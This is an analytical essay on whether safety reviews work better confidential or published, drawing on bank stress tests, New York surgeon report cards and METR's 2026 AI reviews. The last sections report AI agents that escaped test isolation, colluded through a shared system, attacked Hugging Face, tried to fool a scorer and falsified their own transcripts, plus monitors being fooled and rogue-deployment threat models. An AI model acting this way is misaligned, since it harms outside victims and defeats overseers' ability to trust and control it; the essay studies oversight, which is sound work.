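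ASRS reports stay anonymous only if many people could have written each one. The FAA handles roughly 45,000 flights a day, so about 340,000 flights a month fall within a given six-hour block of the day. If a report also reveals that the plane was landing at an airport with 1% of the traffic, about 3,400 flights still match. But a rare type of aircraft might have landed only once that month at a small airfield, and removing the pilot's name would not protect her. NASA would have to delete so much detail that the report would teach other pilots little. Anonymity is even harder to protect when only four companies take part, as in a review of AI developers that the evaluation group METR published in 2026, because a random guess would name the right company a quarter of the time.

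## Bank ratings, stress tests and heart surgery: what publication changed

American bank supervisors give every bank a secret rating, but they publish how much the largest banks would lose in a severe recession. American hospital committees likewise discuss doctors' mistakes in private, with legal protection, while New York and Pennsylvania have published death rates among individual heart surgeons' patients. Researchers have measured how investors, bankers and surgeons responded to the published results, so the evidence on publication is better for banking and heart surgery than for nuclear power or aviation.

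### Two ways of examining a bank

Supervisors must examine every American bank on site at least once a year, or every 18 months for some small ones. They rate its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, whose initials give the CAMELS rating its name (Prescott and Slivinski 2009, *The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure*). They grade each item, and the bank as a whole, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), much as INPO grades a nuclear plant. Only the bank's top management learns the rating, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Should regulators reveal information about banks*. The bank may not publish its report without the supervisor's permission.

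The stress test began as an emergency measure in early 2009. The investment bank Lehman Brothers had collapsed, and investors could not tell which banks would survive a deeper recession. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, estimated the losses of the 19 largest bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) and published the results for each on 7 May. Ten had too little capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Those ten and several others then raised $100 billion in common equity (Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner, 2015, *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests*). The Treasury had promised to supply capital to any qualifying firm that could not raise its own, and one firm needed it. Without that promise, naming the weak banks might have frightened their creditors into withdrawing their money.

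| | Routine examination | Stress test |
|---|---|---|
| What the supervisor wants to know | Whether the bank is sound and well run | Whether it would have enough capital after a severe recession |
| Where the answer comes from | Visits, records, and what the bank tells examiners | Data from the banks, which the Federal Reserve runs through its own models |
| What the public sees | Nothing | Each bank's projected losses and capital |

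The Federal Reserve hesitated before making publication routine. In 2011 it did not name the banks whose dividend plans it had rejected, though some announced the rejection themselves. It published results for individual banks again in 2012, and from 2013 it also named the banks whose plans it rejected and briefly explained why.

### Prescott's case for secret ratings

Edward Prescott, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, set out the candor argument as an economic model in *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?* (2008). A bank that reports bad news has to deal with the supervisor's response and, if the supervisor publishes, with investors and depositors too. A healthy bank doesn't mind, but a troubled one may keep quiet, so the supervisor loses information about the banks it most needs to understand. The supervisor can respond by investigating more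 closely, which costs more. The firm in the worked example about nuclear reviews faces the same choice about whether to report bad news.

Prescott also concluded that letting banks publish their own ratings would have the same effect as making the supervisor publish them. Suppose five banks are worth 100, 90, 80, 70 and 60. Investors can't tell them apart, so they value each at the average, 80. The two best banks gain by publishing their ratings, so they do. The average of the other three is then 70, which gives the bank worth 80 a reason to publish. That leaves an average of 65, so the bank worth 70 publishes too, and everyone can work out which bank is the worst. Supervisors who want to keep ratings secret therefore have to forbid banks from publishing good ratings as well as bad ones.

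INPO's ban on members sharing their reports makes sense for the same reason. If plants with the top grade could advertise it, people would soon wonder about the rest. Publication of the IAEA's reports has not spread in this way, perhaps because its teams give no overall grade for a good plant to advertise.

*Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors' Examination Ratings* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) replies to Prescott that his model leaves out any benefit from publication, such as investors putting pressure on badly run banks. The model also assumes that banks have reasons to mislead supervisors even when the results stay secret, so supervisors have to punish lying anyway. The article proposes publishing the ratings and raising the penalties for lying. This works if supervisors catch most lies, but it works poorly for problems they would seldom find on their own.

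Secrecy has not made banks fully open either. According to ProMarket's *Fear of punishment distorts bank financial reporting* (2022), many problems may go unreported because banks fear penalties from the supervisor, even though it publishes nothing. If so, lighter penalties for banks that come forward might improve candor more than secrecy does.

*Disclosure of Stress Test Results* (2015) models a drawback of secrecy that Prescott's model leaves out. To keep banks talking in private, a regulator has to be lenient about what they reveal, and may let them hold too little capital. Investors expect this and charge banks more to borrow. Publication has drawbacks too, because the regulator must spend more on monitoring and sets capital requirements too high. In the model, publication is better when the regulator's own estimates are relatively inaccurate. The worked example instead supported more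 secrecy for weaker reviewers, but it left out the leniency a reviewer might have to offer.

### What secrecy hid at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after panicked depositors withdrew their money. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Bank Regulation and Supervision Can Weaken Financial Stability* (2024) argues that outsiders might have raised the alarm if they had known more about the bank's investments and uninsured deposits. Much of that information was already in the bank's public accounts, but outsiders could not see how worried the supervisors were. The Federal Reserve disclosed in its own April 2023 review that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers.

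Publishing that count a year earlier might have forced the bank's managers to act, or it might have started the run sooner. It would have put pressure on the supervisors. Prescott and Slivinski suggest in a footnote that publication may push supervisors to act early and that someone should audit them after a failure. The 2023 review was such an audit, but the Federal Reserve was auditing itself.

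Thomas Hoenig proposed partial disclosure when he was vice chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits. According to the ABA Banking Journal, he wanted regulators to consider making large banks publish significant findings, such as examiners' concerns about weak controls. Management could add explanations, and minor findings would stay confidential. This would protect candor about minor lapses, but by Prescott's reasoning a bank would still have the most to lose from telling an examiner about a major one.

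### How investors reacted to the stress tests

Itay Goldstein and Haresh Sapra, two business school professors, reviewed the theory in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* (2013). They concluded that publishing the results is beneficial overall because it makes the financial system more stable. They also described four ways in which it could do harm:

- Banks lend to one another to cover shortages of cash, and may stop lending to a bank that looks weak.
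- Managers may choose investments that do well in the test over better ones.
- Investors and depositors may overreact to a bad result, and Knowledge at Wharton's *Avoiding the slippery slope toward a bank run* describes how this could end in a run.
- Traders may stop doing their own research, and supervisors would then learn less from market prices.

Flannery and colleagues summarise the argument that the damage to lending between banks is likely to be greater in normal times than in a crisis, when many banks are weak and lending has mostly stopped already.

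Flannery and colleagues tested whether investors learned anything from the stress test results that the Federal Reserve published on nine dates from 2009 to 2015. They compared 17 to 23 tested companies with 39 to 53 other large banking companies. For each company, they estimated how its share price would normally have moved over the three days around the announcement and measured how far the actual move differed. Earlier studies had averaged these differences, which can be misleading. If one bank's shares rise by 3% and another's fall by 3%, investors have learned something, but the average is zero. Flannery and colleagues instead averaged the size of the differences, ignoring their direction.

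The tested companies' shares moved by an average of 2.75% beyond what overall market movements explained. The move was larger than usual on all nine dates, and the difference was statistically significant on seven. Trading also increased. The reaction was stronger for companies with more debt or riskier business. Other banks' shares moved too, by 2.38%, so investors also learned something about the industry from the tests. The price of insurance against a bank's default hardly reacted after 2009.

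Publication may have helped investors most by giving them precise numbers. Peristiani, Morgan and Savino found that in 2009 investors had largely worked out which banks were short of capital, but not how short. Bad results are hard to study because there have been so few. Of the 392 share-price reactions examined in *Regulatory stress testing and bank performance*, by Ahnert and colleagues, only 31 were to a failed test.

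Flannery and colleagues also looked for the harms that Goldstein and Sapra had described. The first companies tested gained about four more analysts each than other large banks, and analysts' forecasts became no less accurate. Tested companies did not cut their lending to other banks or significantly change their mix of loans. But apart from 2009, the tests took place in good times. The data also covered only broad loan categories, so a bank could have moved to riskier borrowers within a category unnoticed. Two of the three researchers worked for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and the Federal Reserve runs the tests.

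This study could not test Prescott's model, because a stress test depends much less than a bank examination on what bankers volunteer. The Federal Reserve tells the banks which data it needs and does the calculation itself. The study did not measure whether banks became less open with their examiners.

### Publishing the test as well as the results

Goldstein and Sapra wanted to stop banks from "studying to the test". According to Chicago Booth's *Bank stress tests*, they advised the Federal Reserve to keep its models secret but publish each bank's risks in detail, by type of asset, country and maturity. Outsiders could then judge whether a bank had arranged its business to pass the test.

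In 2025 the Federal Reserve moved towards publishing its stress test models. Business groups had sued it, claiming that the secrecy of its framework broke the law on how agencies make rules, according to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability*. Their complaint was reasonable, since the test determines how much capital a bank must hold and banks could not check the calculation. In October the Federal Reserve (2025) asked for public comment on the models, on how it designs the hypothetical recessions, and on the recession it planned to use in 2026.

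Michael Barr, formerly the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, voted against the proposals. In his *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), he warned that publication would let banks game the test and would give "illusory comfort" about how resilient they were.

In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) adopted a hypothetical recession for its stress test much like the one it had proposed, but froze until 2027 the capital requirements that depend on the test. In the June results, the banks' total capital fell by less than in any test since a reform in 2020, as Campbell reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (2026). This does not prove that the banks gamed the test, because they may have been stronger or the recession easier on them. The freeze also gave them less reason to prepare for this particular test.

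The Federal Reserve finalized the changes on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one, Campbell reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (2026). It will ask for comments every year on the scenarios and on any important change to the models. From 2028 it will average each bank's last two results, and it expects the changes together to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements with little effect on their total, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*. Barr objected again, predicting that the test would lose its credibility.

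The public will now be able to check how supervisors test banks, but banks will also know more about the test. A bank that studies a published model could buy assets whose losses the model underestimates, without lying to supervisors or withholding anything from them.

### Surgeons' death rates

In 1989, New York's health department began collecting data on every coronary bypass operation, in which a surgeon grafts a blood vessel around a blocked artery of the heart. The department published hospitals' death rates in 1990 but wanted to keep individual surgeons' rates private. The newspaper Newsday sued for the surgeons' rates under the state's freedom-of-information law, won, and printed them in December 1991. Pennsylvania published its own report on hospitals and surgeons in 1992.

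A surgeon who accepts very ill patients will lose more of them, so New York adjusted for risk. It predicted each patient's chance of dying from age, other illnesses and the state of the heart. It then calculated

$$\text{risk-adjusted rate} = \frac{\text{actual death rate}}{\text{expected death rate}} \times \text{state average}.$$

*Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* (Edward Hannan and colleagues, 1994) covers the 57,187 patients who had the operation there from 1989 to 1992.

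| | 1989 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who died in hospital | 3.52% | 2.78% |
| Deaths expected, given how ill the patients were | 2.62% | 3.54% |
| Risk-adjusted death rate | 4.17% | 2.45% |

The risk-adjusted rate fell by 41%, but the actual rate fell by only 21%. The rest of the improvement comes from the second row, which shows patients becoming much sicker in three years. Hospitals supplied the information behind that row, and they had a reason to record every illness once their results were public. Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld (1995), in *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons*, found that the recorded share of patients with chronic lung disease rose from about 7% to 17% between 1989 and 1991. The true share is unlikely to have risen that much.

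Death rates were also falling elsewhere. Eric Peterson and colleagues (1998) studied patients in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, and found that the death rate within 30 days of a bypass fell by 33% in New York and 19% nationwide between 1987 and 1992, without adjusting for risk. New York's larger fall suggests that it did something right, but William Ghali and colleagues (1997) found a similar fall in Massachusetts, which did not publish results.

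Northern New England is the most awkward comparison for supporters of publication. In a form of confidential peer review, the heart surgeons of Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont shared their results with one another, trained in quality improvement and visited one another's hospitals, without publishing surgeons' names. Gerald O'Connor and colleagues (1996) reported 24% fewer deaths than expected after this began, but the study had no control group of hospitals, so some of the fall may have happened anyway.

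In New York, publication seems to have worked mainly by embarrassing hospitals. St Peter's Hospital in Albany traced its poor results to emergency patients, about a quarter of whom had died. It began stabilising them before surgery, and the next year none died. Patients made little use of the reports. Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein (1998) interviewed bypass patients in Pennsylvania and found that only 12% had known about the state's report before their operation.

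### Did surgeons avoid the sickest patients?

Risk adjustment removes the reason to turn away sick patients only if it is accurate. Suppose a surgeon believes that a patient has a 20% chance of dying, but the state's formula predicts 10%. Operating would, on average, make the surgeon's record worse. Luck also affects the record. A surgeon who does 100 operations a year with a true death rate of 3% has about a one in 12 chance of losing six or more patients, which would make the recorded rate at least double the true one. New York later combined three years of results for this reason.

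In an earlier survey of Pennsylvania's doctors, published by Schneider and Epstein in 1996, 63% of surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on the most severely ill patients, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for these patients. The doctors surveyed mostly disliked the reports, so they may have exaggerated.

David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite (2003) had better evidence in *Is More Information Better?* Using Medicare records from 1987 to 1994, they compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in states that published no report cards. They measured how ill patients were by their hospital care in the year before admission, which surgeons and hospitals could not inflate to improve their scores. They also followed everyone who had a heart attack, so they did not miss patients whom surgeons had turned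 away, as a study of surgical patients alone would.

Relative to other states, the average bypass patient in New York and Pennsylvania became a few percent healthier. The number of operations rose, and the additional operations went to less ill patients. Sicker patients also became more likely to be treated at teaching hospitals, which helps if those hospitals treat them better. On balance, though, care cost more and sicker heart attack patients did worse, with more of them returning to hospital with heart failure. The researchers concluded that the report cards had reduced welfare, at least in the short run.

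This doesn't directly contradict Hannan's figures. Patients could have become sicker everywhere, but less so in New York than in other states. The two studies also asked different questions. Hannan and colleagues counted deaths only among people who had the operation, so a surgeon who refuses a dangerous case improves the published figure even if the patient dies at home. Dranove and colleagues compared only two states with the rest over a few years, so anything else that changed in those two states at the same time could have affected their result.

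### What doctors tell one another in private

After a patient dies unexpectedly, a hospital committee of doctors may review the case and ask the surgeon what went wrong. Judge Jackson compared INPO's analysts to this kind of committee. Nearly every state protects these committees' discussions from malpractice lawyers to some degree. The patient's medical record is not protected, so a plaintiff can find out what happened in the operating theatre but not what the surgeon's colleagues thought of it. In 2005 Congress added a federal privilege for reports that hospitals send to approved patient safety organisations.

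The evidence that this protection makes doctors more open is weak. *State Medical Peer Review* (Scheutzow, 1999) compared states whose laws gave different amounts of protection. Hospitals in the more protective states did not report more disciplinary actions against doctors to the national database. These reports are only an indirect measure of candor, because a committee can have a frank discussion without disciplining anyone.

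For *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspector general of the federal health department compared the reports that staff make inside their own hospitals with cases of harm that reviewers had found in Medicare patients' records. Staff had reported only 14% of these cases. When they did not report one, it was most often because they had not thought of it as something to report, which legal protection can't change.

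Banking and surgery suggest a distinction, to be tested in other fields, between outcomes that outsiders can measure and information that comes out only if someone admits it. Losses and deaths are measurable, and when authorities published them, the people under review kept supplying data but had a reason to change what the data showed. Surgeons chose healthier patients, and Barr expects banks to choose assets that suit the model. The candor argument is about admissions, such as those a surgeon makes to his colleagues. A safety review usually contains both kinds of information, and the reviewer could publish the measurements while keeping the admissions private.

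Published outcomes can depend on what institutions report about themselves. New York adjusted its heart surgery death rates for patients' illnesses, which the hospitals recorded themselves, and the Federal Reserve's stress tests start from the banks' own data. Publishing outcomes is therefore safest when someone else can check the underlying data.

Researchers could test the other half of the distinction in Florida, where voters amended the state constitution in 2004 to give patients access to records of a hospital's past medical errors, including much of what review committees had kept private. If the candor argument is right, hospital staff there should have begun reporting fewer errors to those committees than staff in other states. Hospitals have the internal reports needed to check this, and could share yearly totals without revealing what anyone said.

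## METR's two reports of 2026: four AI companies and the Hugging Face attack

Outsiders can't count how often an AI company's unreleased models have tried to get around its controls, the way they can count deaths among a surgeon's patients, so they depend on the company to disclose it. In 2026 METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, twice saw confidential evidence of this kind and published conclusions from it. Its May report covered four companies together. Its August report covered a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack was carried out by AI agents, models that act by themselves on a computer, which OpenAI had been testing.

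### Vouching and pooling

In June 2025 METR proposed two ways for AI companies to inform the public about risks without giving away secrets. In vouching, a company publishes a report with the sensitive passages removed, and a trusted intermediary that has read the full text tells the public whether the shorter version is sound. In pooling, an intermediary collects information from several companies and publishes it without revealing which company supplied what.

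With ordinary redaction, readers can't tell whether a missing paragraph contained a trade secret or bad news. Vouching addresses this through an omissions statement, in which the reviewer declares whether anything important to the conclusions was left out. Pooling addresses a company's fear of being singled out, since the company may admit to an embarrassing incident if the incident will be listed with those of other companies.

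In autumn 2025, METR read Anthropic's unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by its models and publicly agreed with the company's assessment. According to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR then planned to regularly assess each company as a whole, instead of one model at a time, and to combine the results into a public assessment of the industry.

### How much an intermediary can vouch for

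An intermediary can only vouch for what it was able to see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four levels of assurance to tell the public how much an auditor had been able to see. The paper has 48 authors, three of them from METR. In an audit, as the paper defines it, outsiders with access to a company's non-public information check its claims about safety and security and judge its practices against relevant standards. The costs in the table are the paper's loose estimates.

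| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with tests of one system and a little internal information | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months, with internal documents, incident records and staff interviews | Problems in areas it did not sample, sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
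| 3, high | Several years, with full access to the models and authority to examine anything | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself or involves several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous, with several independent teams and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers now and level 2 soon for the most advanced. They think levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

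They would also give different readers different versions of the audit report. The company's board and senior executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report. Other employees and relevant government bodies could get a lightly redacted one. The public would get a summary of the audit's scope, level and conclusions, with the auditor's attestation that it is fair. If the company and the auditor disagreed about a redaction, an arbitrator would decide, or a standards body once one exists.

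This would give the public far more than INPO does, but an honest attestation covers only what the auditor knows. At level 1 an auditor takes most of what the company says at face value, so a company could hide a serious incident and the auditor would honestly declare that the summary left out nothing important. For the higher levels, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check what the company held back, such as by randomly sampling its logs and records of computing use. They also want auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do.

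### Four companies in one report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 came from a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that covered 16 February to 16 March. It dealt with the risk of losing control of AI agents that the companies use internally. Such agents can do harm before the public can use them, so a review at product launch would come too late to prevent that harm.

The public report was more than 300 pages long, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that helped METR negotiate the agreements. METR also wrote a private report for each company, so it combined pooling with something like INPO's confidential evaluations. METR took no payment from the companies but does accept free access to models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

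All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) also lists non-public information about how the companies used and monitored agents, how they built their models, and what incentives training gave the models. METR combined incidents the companies reported privately with incidents from their public documents and cases where agents had cheated in METR's own tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gives the total as 44 incidents, including cases where agents escaped from test environments, invented results or tried to hide what they had done.

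METR reached three conclusions about a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that run by themselves without any human's knowledge or permission:

- Agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal one.
- They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept it going if the company made shutting it down a high priority.
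- More robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible in the coming months.

The second conclusion depends partly on monitoring. METR found that the most capable models had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so a company can check that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Some of the evidence came from METR's own tests, in which models had to work without writing anything out. METR also relied on the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained the written reasoning to look legible. If a company had done so, the reasoning might read well without revealing what the model was really doing. METR's tests could not rule this out as firmly as inspecting the training records could.

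METR identified Anthropic as the company that underwent the most demanding test. A METR researcher spent weeks inside the company with access to internal systems, acting as a misbehaving AI agent would, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the company would have caught the researcher almost immediately if it had also monitored the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as it could with an AI model's written reasoning. METR therefore thought that current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitors.

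This tested what the monitors could do, so it depended much less on candor than the rest of the review. It also attached a weakness publicly to Anthropic, the most open company, while readers learned only that monitoring at the four companies was of "variable quality". Anthropic presumably gained some credit for letting METR in, but a company that wanted to avoid bad publicity would have done better to supply documents and have its results reported only as part of the group's.

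Pooling suits the question METR asked, which was how much risk the industry poses in total. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that three companies each have a 1% chance of a serious incident in a year and the fourth has a 10% chance. The chance of at least one incident is

$$1-(0.99^3\times 0.90)\approx 12.7\%.$$

A government that knows only this total can decide whether to worry, but it can't tell that bringing one company up to the others' standard would cut the total to about 4%. The weak company would learn from METR's private reports that it had a problem, but its customers, its regulators and the other three companies would not. INPO at least tells chief executives one another's grades.

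### Can four companies stay anonymous?

METR's four participants are easier to identify than pilots who report to NASA, because there are so few of them. When METR describes an incident that one of them disclosed privately, an outsider guessing at random has a one in four chance of picking the right company. Another participant can rule itself out, so its chance is one in three.

Few people would have to guess at random. The companies publish long documents about their models, former employees talk, and an incident may involve a tool that only one company is known to use. If a clue is $k$ times as likely to appear when the incident happened at company A as when it happened at any of the others, and all $N$ companies seemed equally likely before, the chance that it was company A is

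$$\frac{k}{k+N-1}.$$

| How many times likelier the clue is if it was company A ($k$) | Outsider, 4 companies | Rival in the review, 4 companies | Outsider, 40 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no clue) | 25% | 33% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 57% | 67% | 9% |
| 10 | 77% | 83% | 20% |

When only four companies take part, a fairly weak clue is enough to make one of them the main suspect. METR can remove details until no clue is left, but those details would also help other companies prevent a similar incident. It could also withhold the participants' names, which would enlarge the pool of suspects, but then the public wouldn't know which companies had been reviewed.

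Denials by the other companies could also reveal which one a report left unnamed. If a report stated that one of the four had weak monitoring, each of the other three would gain by announcing that it was not the one. As with Prescott's banks, a pooled review would have to forbid its members to advertise good results, and the companies would have to follow that rule while competing for the same customers and staff.

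When METR reports that the four companies said they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look legible, it in effect names each of them. If one had refused to say so, METR would have had to write "some companies" or drop the point. A reviewer of a small group can therefore be precise only when every member looks good. Readers can't tell from "variable quality," for example, whether one company lagged behind or each had good and bad monitors.

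Imperfect anonymity may still make companies more open. In the worked example, if the public spread its suspicion evenly over four firms, the firm with the flaw would lose 5 instead of 20, and a reviewer that could find a quarter of flaws on its own could publish 60% of what it knew instead of 15%. But the other three firms would also lose 5 each for a flaw they did not have. The safest company has the most reason to resent this, and it can decline to take part next time.

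METR's website lists a second exercise for August to October 2026, so the first at least did not end the practice. A more telling sign would be whether companies keep reporting incidents that no outsider could have found.

### What the agents did in July

OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They published the results in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

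OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. Many of the agents received impossible tasks, because the flaw was not usable, and they looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate through a shared system that it used to supply them with software. They sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to join the attack.

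The agents recognised that the attack fell outside their task. METR judged that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer, and were less interested in stealing answers. The agents believed that the scorer would check their transcripts, the records of their reasoning and actions, for cheating, though OpenAI had not set up such a check. They developed ways to falsify the record of their actions, and METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All the falsifications it found were small tests.

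The agents under investigation had tried to tamper with METR's evidence, and some had succeeded. METR could read what the agents had written as they worked, which no INPO team can do with a technician, but it still had to consider whether an agent had falsified something so well that nobody noticed. It thought this unlikely, partly because it saw no half-successful attempts at anything so ambitious.

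### How two days became six

METR agreed the terms with OpenAI on 29 July. It could study the transcripts only at OpenAI's offices, and they planned a single two-day visit.

On that visit OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts at first and about 200 more later, which it had picked by searching for signs of the steps in the attack. METR received the full set of messages late on the last day. METR explained in a draft that it could not draw confident conclusions, because it did not know how OpenAI had put the data together or what was missing. It also sent OpenAI a list of the further data it would need, but offered to publish without them if it could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted, saying that collecting the rest would take too long, and invited the investigators back on 5 and 6 August to work on what they had.

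During its second visit, METR found a way to measure the gaps. The messages and the transcripts recorded the same events separately, so the author of every message should appear in the transcripts. METR took a random sample of 100 messages. Fifteen concerned the attack, and METR could find who wrote only three of them. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages about the attack and concluded that METR had seen roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

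METR reported this in its next draft, and OpenAI invited it back again. On 15 and 16 August it received nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which it already had. They were chosen by a simple rule that included any agent in the test that had used the main message board. This time, in a sample of 100 messages, METR traced 93 to the exact action that sent them and six to a likely author, but could not trace the last one. If agents missing from the data had written 5% of the messages, a sample of 100 would contain one or none of theirs only about 4% of the time. METR's claim that its transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity therefore seems sound, provided that the set of messages, which also came from OpenAI, was complete.

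METR's findings changed considerably on the last visit, when it first worked out how the agents had organised their large joint projects and learned that some had succeeded in falsifying their transcripts. Its brief asked whether the agents had tried to conceal their actions, so if METR had stopped after two days, it would have given the public a seriously incomplete answer.

OpenAI deserves credit for supplying more data than it had promised. METR could not force it to hand over anything, but the sequence of events suggests that OpenAI supplied the extra data because METR could publish a description of what was missing, which OpenAI would have had to explain to its critics. ICAO put similar pressure on countries that refused to publish their audits.

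Even with the fuller data, three people could not read some 1,300 transcripts, many millions of words long. They gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, using about $400,000 of free credit from the company. Sol was one of the two models whose agents had taken part in the attack, though only about 5% of the agents ran on it. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and could not rule out that Sol had deliberately misled the investigators. Wijk called Sol "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. An outside reviewer that depends on the company's own product for its analysis is less independent than its published terms suggest, even if nobody at the company intends this.

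### What OpenAI removed

Under the agreement, METR could describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. They tried to agree on wording that would indicate what kind of information was missing.

These are some of the results:

- METR's private report contained more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others and marked them as paraphrases.
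- OpenAI removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model in the attack, a research model that it had not released.
- METR first calculated that technical interruptions had erased 7.5% of the agents' activity on the message board, then put the true figure at 3% to 4%. OpenAI removed the reasons why the first figure was too high.

Readers have to trust METR on the lower figure, but they know that there is a reason for it, that METR has seen the reason, and that OpenAI considers it a trade secret. Residents near a nuclear plant get no comparable information about what INPO found there.

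METR states on the report's first page that, apart from what it notes in the text, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". METR had explained that it would use this omissions statement to reveal any important redaction that the two sides could not agree how to describe. OpenAI therefore had a reason to compromise, because the alternative was a warning at the top of the report.

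The declaration has two limits. METR itself judged what was important, and the declaration covers only OpenAI's redactions, although OpenAI also influenced the report through its comments. After receiving them, METR corrected the draft and edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. These changes may well have made the report more accurate, and METR discloses that it made them, but readers can't see what they were.

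Companies and reviewers may also disagree about what counts as a secret. A person with knowledge of past dealings with AI companies told Reuters that what the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk. The missing details about how OpenAI trained the main model may be an example, since they could help a competitor but might also help explain why the agents behaved as they did.

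### What OpenAI left out of the scope

The omissions statement is about passages that OpenAI removed from the report. OpenAI had already excluded several subjects by setting the scope, which confined the investigation to 26 June to 13 July. Nearly everything METR read dated from 7 July or later. METR did not examine the agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training, which had been going on since May according to OpenAI, or their continued break-ins to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

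The day before the agreement, METR had published a list of what an independent investigation should cover. Six of the seven questions it settled on with OpenAI resemble items on that list. The seventh, added at OpenAI's request, was whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. This was a fair question, and METR concluded that the impossible tasks had driven agents to cheat. But the agreed questions omitted three items on METR's list: whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

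The Decoder reported that METR also wanted outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse training data. At OpenAI, METR could not run the main model involved, which the company said it had shut down, encrypted and closed to its own researchers too. That may have been a sensible precaution after an attack, but it prevented outsiders from testing whether the model would do the same again.

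Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, told the newspaper that the investigation covered a small part of what had happened and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the agents' break-in at OpenAI mattered more for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem. His criticism carries some weight because Redwood's chief scientist was one of the three investigators. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the collaboration set an important precedent and that the company would use what it learned to better support future investigations.

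OpenAI published its own 38-page account on the same day, covering the two months in less depth. METR had not seen it beforehand and did not check it. The public therefore has an outside investigation of about one week and only OpenAI's own account of the rest. Most readers would not notice this difference, because both reports came out together and covered the same attack.

Hugging Face reported that it had cut off the agents on 13 July, an independent account that matched METR's transcripts on that point. Most incidents inside an AI company, including the break-in at OpenAI that METR could not examine, have no outside victim who can publish a separate account.

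Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, argues that AI companies have no special excuse for limiting access. She told the newspaper that outsiders can examine nuclear and aircraft systems even though their makers also guard intellectual property. She is right about access, but INPO and WANO get it partly by promising to publish nothing about individual plants, whereas METR published a detailed account of one company's failure within seven weeks.

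### Writing with the next invitation in mind

METR also disclosed in a footnote that its investigators knew while they worked that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. METR writes that this "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redacting the report, though it stands by its substantive claims and conclusions.

Wahlström and colleagues could only infer that publication makes nuclear reviewers more diplomatic, but METR's reviewers say this about themselves. They wanted to protect their chance of being given access again, whereas the candor argument is about protecting people who tell reviewers something in confidence.

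The published report still describes OpenAI's agents attacking another company for days, so any softening probably affected emphasis more than facts. METR and OpenAI could find out how much softening there was, because METR sent OpenAI at least four versions of the report. Most of the differences between the early versions came from new evidence, but the draft of 19 August and the version published a week later rest on the same data. An outsider bound to secrecy could compare those two and publish a count of the statements that had become weaker. The IAEA could do the same with its restricted notes and final reports.

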